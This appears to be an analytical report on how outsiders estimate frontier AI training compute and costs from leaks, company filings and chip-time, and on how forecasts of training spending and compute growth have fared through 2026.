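Altman's remark is a weak check on the leak. "More than $100 million" sets no upper limit, and if it refers to the whole project, it would also be consistent with a final run that cost $20 million. A high figure also suited OpenAI, since it might discourage potential competitors.

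### GPT-4.5's cluster

Epoch AI estimated GPT-4.5's training cost directly from chip-time because it had better evidence about the chips than about the number of operations. It believes OpenAI trained the model at a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, probably from May to September 2024. It put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, based on satellite images and another outside estimate. It assumed a run of 90 to 165 days and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

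Multiplying the three low values gives $130 million, and the three high values give $1.2 billion. That range is wider than Epoch AI's evidence implies, because each input has only a 10% chance of being below its low value and a 10% chance of being above its high one. If the inputs are independent, the 80% interval for the cost is about $205 million to $750 million, with a middle estimate of $390 million.

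The estimate's main weakness is its assumption that one training run occupied the whole cluster for the whole period. A satellite image shows how big a site is but not what OpenAI ran there. If OpenAI used some of the chips for other work, the estimate is too high.

At 40% utilization, this cluster would have supplied between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's older figure for GPT-4.5, apparently based on benchmark scores, was 6.4 × 10²⁵. Even the smallest plausible cluster, running for the shortest plausible time, would have produced a total that low only if utilization was 21%. The benchmark method therefore probably underestimated GPT-4.5's compute, by a factor of about four if the middle of the cluster estimate is right. Epoch AI's later figure of 3.8 × 10²⁶ is within the cluster estimate's range, but it may be based on the same evidence.

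### OpenAI's spending in 2024

Company accounts cover everything a lab spent, so they can show how much of its computing went into final training runs. The Information and The New York Times reported on financial documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024. OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion that year on compute for training and $1.8 billion on inference (running models for users). It also listed $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years".

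Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI spread the research cost over two years, which put the full amount at $2 billion and total R&D compute at $5 billion. It then estimated that OpenAI had spent about $480 million, or 9.6% of R&D compute, on the final runs of models released from about the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

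The two-year assumption hardly matters, since the share falls to 8% if OpenAI spread the research cost over three years. The cost of GPT-4.5 matters much more, because the middle estimate of $390 million is about four-fifths of the total for final runs. Its 80% interval alone corresponds to 4–15% of R&D compute. The cost of Sora Turbo, a video model, is also very uncertain. Epoch AI's range for its training compute is 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, and the high end would cost about $140 million at $2 per GPU-hour and 40% utilization. Even in the most expensive scenario for GPT-4.5, $1.2 billion, final runs would account for well below half of the $5 billion.

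The investor documents are also imperfect evidence, because they included projections for the last quarter of the year and OpenAI prepared them to raise money. They presumably also leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in Microsoft's products. As a rough check, spending $1.8 billion on inference would leave a margin of about 50% on OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion, which is plausible.

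Electricity capacity provides a better check. OpenAI later disclosed that its data centres had a capacity of 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts these figures into H100 equivalents, using the power each type of chip needs and the mix of chips NVIDIA was selling. It separately estimates H100 equivalents from OpenAI's reported cloud bills, which were $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. The estimates for the end of 2024 are 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending, and those for the end of 2025 are 1.74 million and 1.64 million. The spending totals journalists reported were evidently about right, but this comparison doesn't show how OpenAI divided the money between training and other uses.

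### The MiniMax and Z.ai prospectuses

The low share of spending that went to final training runs could have been specific to OpenAI in that year. In January 2026, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange and had to publish their R&D compute spending. Denain and Wu compared these amounts with the estimated cost of training the models each company released. They shifted the release window one quarter later than the spending period, because a company pays for computing before the model comes out.

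| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending period | 2024 | Q4 2024 – Q3 2025 | Q3 2024 – Q2 2025 |
| R&D compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Final runs' share | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Implied cost of final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |
| Other R&D compute per dollar of final runs | $9.40 | $3.40 | $7.10 |

The last row gives some context for Nathan Lambert's guess that DeepSeek's pretraining experiments took two to four times the compute of V3's published run. MiniMax is within that range, while OpenAI and Z.ai are far above it. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because R&D compute also includes compute used for synthetic data and unreleased models.

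Only the R&D totals come from the prospectuses. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from training compute, utilization and chip prices. To measure the uncertainty, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges. They used the same price and pretraining utilization for all models in each repetition, reasoning that these mostly reflect market conditions. Errors in them therefore don't average out across models. Even if the training compute of every model were known exactly, the ranges for price and utilization would make each company's total for final runs uncertain by a factor of about 1.7 in either direction. That gives 80% intervals of roughly 13–39% of the R&D total for MiniMax and 7–21% for Z.ai.

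The training compute is also uncertain. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that Denain and Wu estimate cost $18 million (90% interval: $5 million to $51 million). They considered the estimate reasonable partly because the Hailuo models brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue. Without those models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% (90% interval: 6.4% to 23.5%). But that calculation removes Hailuo's final runs and leaves its experiments in the R&D total, so it understates the share for the other models.

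The R&D totals may also be too low. In a separate breakdown of company spending, Epoch AI lists $142 million of R&D compute for MiniMax in the first three quarters of 2025, slightly more than Denain and Wu use for four quarters. It lists $183 million for Z.ai in the first half of 2025, which would leave only $33 million of Denain and Wu's total for the preceding half-year. Z.ai's total also excludes the cost of hardware it owns. If the true totals are higher, final runs were an even smaller share of them.

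All three shares measure spending rather than operations. Chips often sit idle between experiments or while researchers fix bugs, whereas a final run keeps them busy. If final runs took 10% of the spending but used chips twice as efficiently as other R&D, they would account for 18% of the operations.

Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs, because they can copy what already works. MiniMax fits this and Z.ai doesn't, and with only three companies, Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion. But final runs were a minority of R&D compute at all three, even though OpenAI spent 20 to 35 times as much as the others.

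### Anthropic's filing

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed publicly to sell shares in the United States. Its registration statement (S-1) gave outsiders a much more detailed view of a leading lab's costs. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier.

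Anthropic wanted investors to see a profitable business. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise about $56 billion to $63 billion. But a company that misstates its finances in a prospectus risks lawsuits and penalties, so the financial figures in it deserve more trust than a remark on stage. Still, the accounts for 2026 are unaudited, and the cover notes that no regulator has passed judgment on the prospectus's accuracy.

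Anthropic's IPO filing reports the cost of serving customers but has no separate line for training. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimated the compute spending left for R&D by subtracting that cost and an upper estimate of the cost of free access to Claude.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
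| Serving customers (cost of revenue) | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (52%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

About two-thirds of Anthropic's compute spending went on something other than serving users. That part grew fivefold in a year, while the cost of serving users little more than doubled. The split depends partly on Anthropic's accounting, because the company runs all its chips as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost.

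The last row is also broader than training because it includes the cost of Anthropic's own employees using Claude, which may be large. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. Treating the whole $5.93 billion as training compute would include a great deal of ordinary text generation.

### How earlier figures compare

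The filing can be used to check outsiders' figures for Anthropic's spending. Journalists had reported that the company spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI split this into $4.1 billion for R&D and $2.7 billion for inference. It estimated the inference amount from Anthropic's reported revenue and a reported gross margin of 40%. AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026) gives $7.33 billion of infrastructure spending for that year, from a draft of the filing that leaked in September. The journalists' total was 7% lower, within the 20% error that Epoch AI had allowed for.

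The 60/40 split between R&D and inference also looks plausible. In the filing, compute that didn't serve customers or free users was at least 52% of the total in early 2025 and at least 66% in early 2026, so about 60% for 2025 would fit. The 40% margin fits too, although Anthropic kept only 12% of its revenue after serving costs in the first half of 2025. To reach $2.7 billion for the year, it would have needed a margin of about 51% in the second half, which is between that 12% and the 85% it reported for early 2026.

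Not all the figures in those reports match later ones. The reports implied total expenses of $9.7 billion in 2025, but AI Central's later figures of $4.6 billion in revenue and an $8 billion operating loss imply $12.6 billion. Part of the difference may arise because the earlier estimate used a measure of losses that leaves out some costs.

Leaked figures reported by the writer Ed Zitron, a critic of the industry, also fit the accounts. OSnews' *This is how much Anthropic and Cursor spend on Amazon Web Services* recounts his report that Anthropic spent $2.66 billion on Amazon's cloud from January to September 2025, against estimated revenue of $2.55 billion. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) gives revenue of $2.545 billion for the same period. The amended filing also implies that Anthropic's total compute bill for those nine months was about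 $4.4 billion. Amazon's share would then be 60%, which is reasonable for a company that also rented chips from Google.

Zitron's interpretation has done less well. He argued that the gap between Anthropic's revenue and its cloud bills would widen as the company grew, but in the first half of 2026 its revenue was nearly twice its total compute cost. His leak also combined training and serving costs in one bill, so it didn't show whether Anthropic was losing money on each customer.

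In a memo to investors, OpenAI also put Anthropic's data-centre capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Yet Anthropic's reported cloud spending that year was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI lists several possible reasons, including cheaper chips and growth concentrated late in the year. The accounts support the explanation of late growth. Anthropic spent about $2.9 billion on compute in the last quarter of 2025, more than in the whole first half, so its annual spending understates its capacity in December.

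The evidence for OpenAI's 2025 spending is looser. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes leaked audited accounts, which Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI had costs of $34 billion and paid close to half of that, up to about $17 billion, to Microsoft. This is near the $16.3 billion that journalists had reported for cloud computing. But OpenAI also rents from Oracle and CoreWeave, and its payments to Microsoft may cover more than chips, so the match could be partly coincidence.

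Suppliers' filings can also reveal a lab's contracts. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, disclosed in its filing that Anthropic was paying xAI $1.25 billion a month for compute, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Anthropic's filing later put the payments at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, expected in December 2026. Because Anthropic rents some of xAI's chips, a forecaster should subtract them before using the size of xAI's clusters to estimate the most compute a new Grok model could have taken.

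### From a company's total to one training run

Outsiders' estimates of total spending have thus been fairly accurate, but estimating one model's compute from a total is much harder. Anthropic reportedly spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024, the year it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* mentions reports that the model had cost billions, but Amodei's statement suggests $20–50 million, or only 1–2% of the year's compute budget. The total alone would have given an upper limit on Sonnet's cost 50 to 125 times higher than that estimate.

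At $2 per H100-hour and 35% utilization, $5.93 billion would buy 3.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If 10–23% of that went to final runs, as at the other three companies, Anthropic's final runs would total about 4 × 10²⁶ to 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This total can't be split among individual models, because Anthropic develops several at once and its accounts don't show how it divided the compute among them. The share for final runs may also be lower at Anthropic in 2026 than it was at OpenAI in 2024, because employees now use the models much more.

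The timing of a single release can change the result too. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in 2024 but released it in February 2025. Epoch AI's one-quarter delay puts the model in the 2024 accounts. If Epoch AI had counted only models released during 2024, the share for final runs would have been about 2% instead of 9.6%.

Dollars are also an unreliable measure of computing operations when prices change. Anthropic's compute bill rose from about $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to about $9.9 billion in the third. But Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that $5 billion of the third-quarter bill was for chips rented at short notice, which cost significantly more than chips under long contracts. If they cost twice as much, and Anthropic rented none at short notice in the second quarter, its computing power grew by only about a third.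 A forecaster who assumed a constant price would have estimated growth of nearly 80%.

Future commitments are an even worse guide to current use. Anthropic has signed purchase and lease agreements worth about $895 billion, but only $69.8 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Google's and Meta's accounts are less useful still, because their AI labs share data centres with advertising and other businesses.

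A company's total spending can at least rule out very high compute estimates. At 40% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, the 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP that Mertens and colleagues assumed for GPT-4.5 would have cost $5.6 billion, more than OpenAI spent on all its R&D compute in 2024.

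## How forecasts of frontier training compute and cost have fared

By late 2026, forecasters could start comparing several predictions about frontier training runs with what had happened. One of the best documented is in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), where Cottier, Rahman and colleagues predicted that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027.

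"The rising costs of training frontier AI models" studied 41 models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. For each one, it estimated how much value the chips, servers and networking lost during the final training run, and added the cost of electricity. This "amortized" cost was $40 million for GPT-4, and at the frontier it had grown 2.4x a year since 2016. At that rate, it would grow 28-fold from GPT-4's release to the start of 2027, reaching $1.1 billion.

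The result depends heavily on the growth rate. The 90% interval of 2.0x to 2.9x a year gives $560 million to $2.3 billion. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) reports a rate equivalent to 2.8x a year, which gives $2.1 billion. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites an Epoch AI rate of 3.5x a year since 2020, which gives $4.7 billion.

### The billion-dollar training run

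Training costs in mid-2025 were roughly in line with the forecast. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released that July, took 246 million H100-hours and $490 million to train. That is $2 per chip-hour, about what it cost to rent an H100. Cottier and colleagues found that rental prices give costs about twice as high as their amortized method, so Grok 4's cost by that method would be closer to $245 million, compared with the $305 million their trend predicts for that date.

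Costs seem to have fallen behind the trend since then. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts the highest amortized cost in Epoch AI's database, which rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026. Growth of 2.4x a year would have raised it 18-fold. But the database excludes runs whose cost nobody has been able to estimate.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is the most likely candidate for a more expensive run. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts its cost at $500 million to $1 billion, assuming 100,000 GPUs, 90 to 120 days and $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour. Infobae doesn't give a source for the duration. Halving the cost to approximate the amortized method gives $250 million to $500 million, below the trend value of about $830 million for that month. A more expensive model could still appear before 2027, but the forecast looks too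 high.

Dario Amodei expected billion-dollar runs even sooner. Cottier and colleagues report that in 2024 he said developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year and up to $10 billion within two years. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained in 2024, probably cost around $390 million. If Infobae's figures for Astra are about right, the $10 billion forecast was at least ten times too high.

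These scores assume that Amodei meant the cost of using the chips for one run, not the cost of buying them. Cottier and colleagues estimate that buying the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million, 20 times the amortized cost of the run. *Sovereign by necessity?* puts a 100,000-GPU cluster at $3 billion to $5 billion. At that price per chip, the 40,000 to 100,000 H100s that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4.5 would have cost $1.2 billion to $5 billion, so Amodei's 2024 figure would have been too low if he meant the purchase cost. Forecasts of a "billion-dollar model" can't be scored reliably unless the forecaster specifies which cost.

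### Growth in training compute

The most widely used compute trend is Epoch AI's estimate that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. The trend follows the five models with the most training compute at each point in time. Epoch AI still gave this rate in November 2026.

Two training runs give a rough test of the forecasts. GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and Grok 4, the largest run in Epoch AI's list, took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶. That is a 24-fold increase in 28 months, or 3.9x a year. GPT-4 may have been above the trend when it came out, which would make growth since then look slow.

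The Grok 4 figure may also be too high. Getting 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP from 246 million H100-hours requires 57% utilization of the chips' 16-bit peak, slightly more than the best published figures for large runs. The training may have used faster 8-bit arithmetic. If it didn't, a more typical utilization of 40% would give 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and growth of 3.4x a year since GPT-4.

Training compute grew much more slowly for the best models than for the largest ones. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Growth of 5x a year would have increased compute 56-fold over that period. The two trends can differ because the model trained with the most compute isn't always the most capable. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than three times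 GPT-4's compute but didn't clearly beat competitors' best models.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Trend extrapolation failed most clearly with GPT-5. OpenAI had raised training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT generation. Continuing that pattern would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining compute, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* But Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out six months before GPT-5. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that GPT-5 took about a fifth of Grok 4's compute. That is roughly 10²⁶ FLOP, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁶ for GPT-4.5.

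Epoch AI attributes the drop to reasoning training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. With reasoning training, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, and it required far less additional compute because post-training was so small.

Epoch AI estimates that a developer using reasoning training could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, GPT-4.5 costs $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training. With reasoning training, the same performance takes $20 million of pretraining, and post-training still costs $2 million. Epoch AI calls the tenfold reduction a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

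This explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller run, but not why it didn't use the same methods on GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's explanation is that reasoning training requires a lot of testing, and each test takes longer and uses more compute on a larger model. OpenAI also needed good practice problems, which take time to design and collect.

OpenAI probably didn't want to wait. Anthropic's models had been better at coding, and people had been expecting a "GPT-5" since late 2023. Epoch AI analyst Josh You told Transformer he believes OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 to be worse at coding than a Claude Sonnet model and saw this as a disaster. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, but Epoch AI isn't sure how much this mattered, because OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one.

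The comparison covers only the final training runs. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's total development compute was probably higher than GPT-4.5's, since projections showed OpenAI's R&D compute spending rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to reverse the drop. Post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon match pretraining compute, and tripling it would then require a much larger total budget. OpenAI was also about to get many more chips. Epoch AI was less sure how long renewed growth would last, and warned that a shortage of text or practice environments could prevent that growth.

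### What OpenAI has revealed about GPT-6 Astra

Epoch AI's prediction was probably right. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI described Astra as its largest training run yet, with more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's chief executive gave a similar number and identified the chips as Grace Blackwell, the type that includes the GB200.

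The number of chips is only one of the four quantities needed to calculate training compute. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman declined to discuss Astra's size or architecture. If training lasted as long as Infobae reported and ran on GB200s at 40% of their 16-bit peak, Astra took 7.7 × 10²⁶ to 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is 2 to 2.7 times the estimate for GPT-4.5, and would mean training compute has grown about 3x a year since GPT-4.

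Astra could still have used fewer operations than GPT-4.5 if reinforcement learning, which uses chips very inefficiently, took up most of the run. Average utilization would have to be below 15–20%. If half the chip-time went to reinforcement learning at 5% utilization and the rest to pretraining at 40%, the total would be 4.3 × 10²⁶ to 5.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, still above GPT-4.5.

Forecasts based on the name "GPT-6" did much worse. The blog Astral Codex Ten, quoted in the index entry *GPT-6*, put the likely training cost at $25 billion to $75 billion. Two more 100-fold increases in compute after GPT-4 would have required about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 200 times the highest figure above. But OpenAI chooses which model to call GPT-6, and it can use the name before it reaches that much compute.

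### Scoring the forecasts

The table scores cost forecasts as the cost of one final run, not the price of buying the chips.

| Forecast | Date | Basis | Outcome so far | Confidence in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues: about $1 billion for the costliest run by the start of 2027 | 2024 | 2.4x yearly growth from GPT-4 | Probably two to four times too high | Low |
| Amodei: close to $1 billion for one run in 2024 | 2024 | Statement without a published method | Probably two to three times too high | Moderate |
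| Amodei: up to $10 billion for one run within two years | 2024 | Same | At least ten times too high | Moderate |
| Epoch AI: frontier compute grows 5x a year | Trend since 2020 | Five largest models at any time | 3.4x to 3.9x from GPT-4 to Grok 4, perhaps 3x to Astra | Moderate to mid-2025, low since |
| GPT-5 would take about 10²⁷ FLOP | Before GPT-5 | 100-fold growth per generation | About ten times too high | High that it was too high, low on the factor |
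| GPT-6 would cost $25–75 billion | Before GPT-6 | No calculation given | At least 25 times too high | High that it was far too high |
| Epoch AI: GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5 | September 2025 | Limits to cheap post-training growth, more chips | Probably right | Fairly high |
| Investors: cheaper training would reduce demand for chips | January 2025 | DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | Wrong about total spending | High |
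| Amodei: labs would still train multi-billion-dollar models | January 2025 | Labs reinvest savings in better models | Right that spending would grow, no confirmed run at that price | Moderate |

Confidence is low for the newest models because, as of October 2026, no closed frontier model released that year appears to have a public training-compute estimate. The developers don't publish the inputs, and Epoch AI doesn't apply its benchmark method to reasoning models. Some authors assume a figure instead. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for 2026 frontier runs, less than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 a year earlier, and includes it in a fit that gives growth of 3.5x a year. Because the endpoint is assumed, the fit can't test whether growth has slowed. Epoch AI's 5x trend has a related problem, since it can't include large runs that nobody can estimate.

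The next test of these forecasts may be a much larger run. NVIDIA chief executive Jensen Huang has mentioned plans for 400,000 GPUs, without giving a date. If OpenAI used all of them for one run, the run would cost $2.2 billion to $4 billion under Infobae's assumptions about duration and price.

### A bet about GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3

Open models can settle some forecasts that closed models can't. In an online exchange in 2025, one participant offered to bet that compute efficiency wouldn't keep improving at the steady rates some AI forecasts assumed, such as 3.5x or 4.6x a year. Another proposed testing whether a newer model could match GPT-4, by then two years old, on practical tasks such as software engineering with a tenth of the compute. He added that DeepSeek-V3 and R1 already seemed to do this.

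Epoch AI's compute estimates didn't quite support him. They were 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 3.4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3, a ratio of about six, and he corrected himself. His opponent added that an efficiency gain of 3.5x a year implies a ninefold saving over the 21 months between the two releases.

But V3 was also better than GPT-4. An improvement worth 1.5 times the compute would be enough to close the gap between six and nine. On GPQA Diamond, where scores rise about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, that is about two points. GPT-4o, which DeepSeek considered roughly level with V3, beat GPT-4 by 16 points. The opponent's calculation is stronger if we count from the end of training, because GPT-4 had finished training by about August 2022, as Brockman told Stratechery. V3 would then have to be about six points better than GPT-4, which it probably was.

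The opponent also argued that Chinchilla was a better baseline than GPT-4 because GPT-4 hadn't been trained compute-optimally. The leaked figures for GPT-4 imply about 46 tokens per active parameter, and a dense model trained at that ratio would waste less than a tenth of its compute. GPT-4 is a mixture of experts, so this is only a rough guide, but it doesn't suggest the inefficiency was large.

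His objection about distillation is harder to dismiss, because V3 learned from R1's outputs and perhaps from OpenAI's models. The participants were also measuring different things. One wanted to test efficiency on standard language-model benchmarks over a long period, while the other cared about useful work and thought those benchmarks might miss gains from reinforcement learning.

I think V3 shows that, within two years of GPT-4's release, a developer could match it with much less compute. It doesn't show that the saving would have been as large without stronger models to learn from, or that compute requirements will keep falling at the same rate.

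### Errors about efficiency and errors about strategy

A forecast of training compute can fail because the forecaster misjudged how much capability a given amount of compute produces, or because the developer chose to use its compute differently than the forecaster expected. One way to tell which happened is to check whether the forecaster would have predicted the model's capability correctly if they had known its compute.

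tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, did roughly this for GPT-4.5. The essay uses eight text-only Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, all released within eight months, to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. It then extrapolates from GPT-4, assuming that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much. GPT-4.5 scored on the trend or slightly above it.

GPT-4.5's result is evidence against the idea that OpenAI made GPT-5 smaller because pretraining had stopped working. But it is only a partial success for the trend. OpenAI had two years to improve its methods after GPT-4, so GPT-4.5 should have been well above a trend line based only on compute. The result is slightly more disappointing if GPT-4.5 used 18 times as much compute as GPT-4, as Epoch AI estimates.

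The forecasts of GPT-5's compute were therefore wrong mainly about OpenAI's strategy. Better methods were part of the reason, since reasoning training made a smaller run attractive. But OpenAI could also have used those methods to train a better model at GPT-4.5's scale, which is what Amodei says companies usually do with efficiency gains. Instead, it used part of the gain to make GPT-5's final run smaller.

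A forecast can also get the direction right for the wrong reason. *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5* predicted that land rules, energy supply and construction times would slow the growth in GPUs. Growth in OpenAI's training runs slowed one model earlier than predicted, mainly because post-training was a cheaper way to improve models.

AI companies' total spending on compute kept rising after DeepSeek's releases, contrary to the expectations of investors who sold NVIDIA shares. Those investors were right that matching an existing model had become much cheaper, and GPT-5's final run probably used less compute than its predecessor's. But Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that compute spending is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. Anthropic's rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

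Much of that money goes to experiments, which forecasts based on final runs leave out. Cottier and colleagues estimated the full cost of developing GPT-4 and three other models by assuming, based on older models such as GPT-3, that total development compute was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. The later spending shares for whole companies imply multiples of about 4 for MiniMax, 8 for Z.ai and 10 for OpenAI. Those totals cover more than the released models, so the earlier range could still be right for a single model. But a forecaster who correctly predicted the cost of every final run could still have greatly underestimated how much compute the companies would buy.
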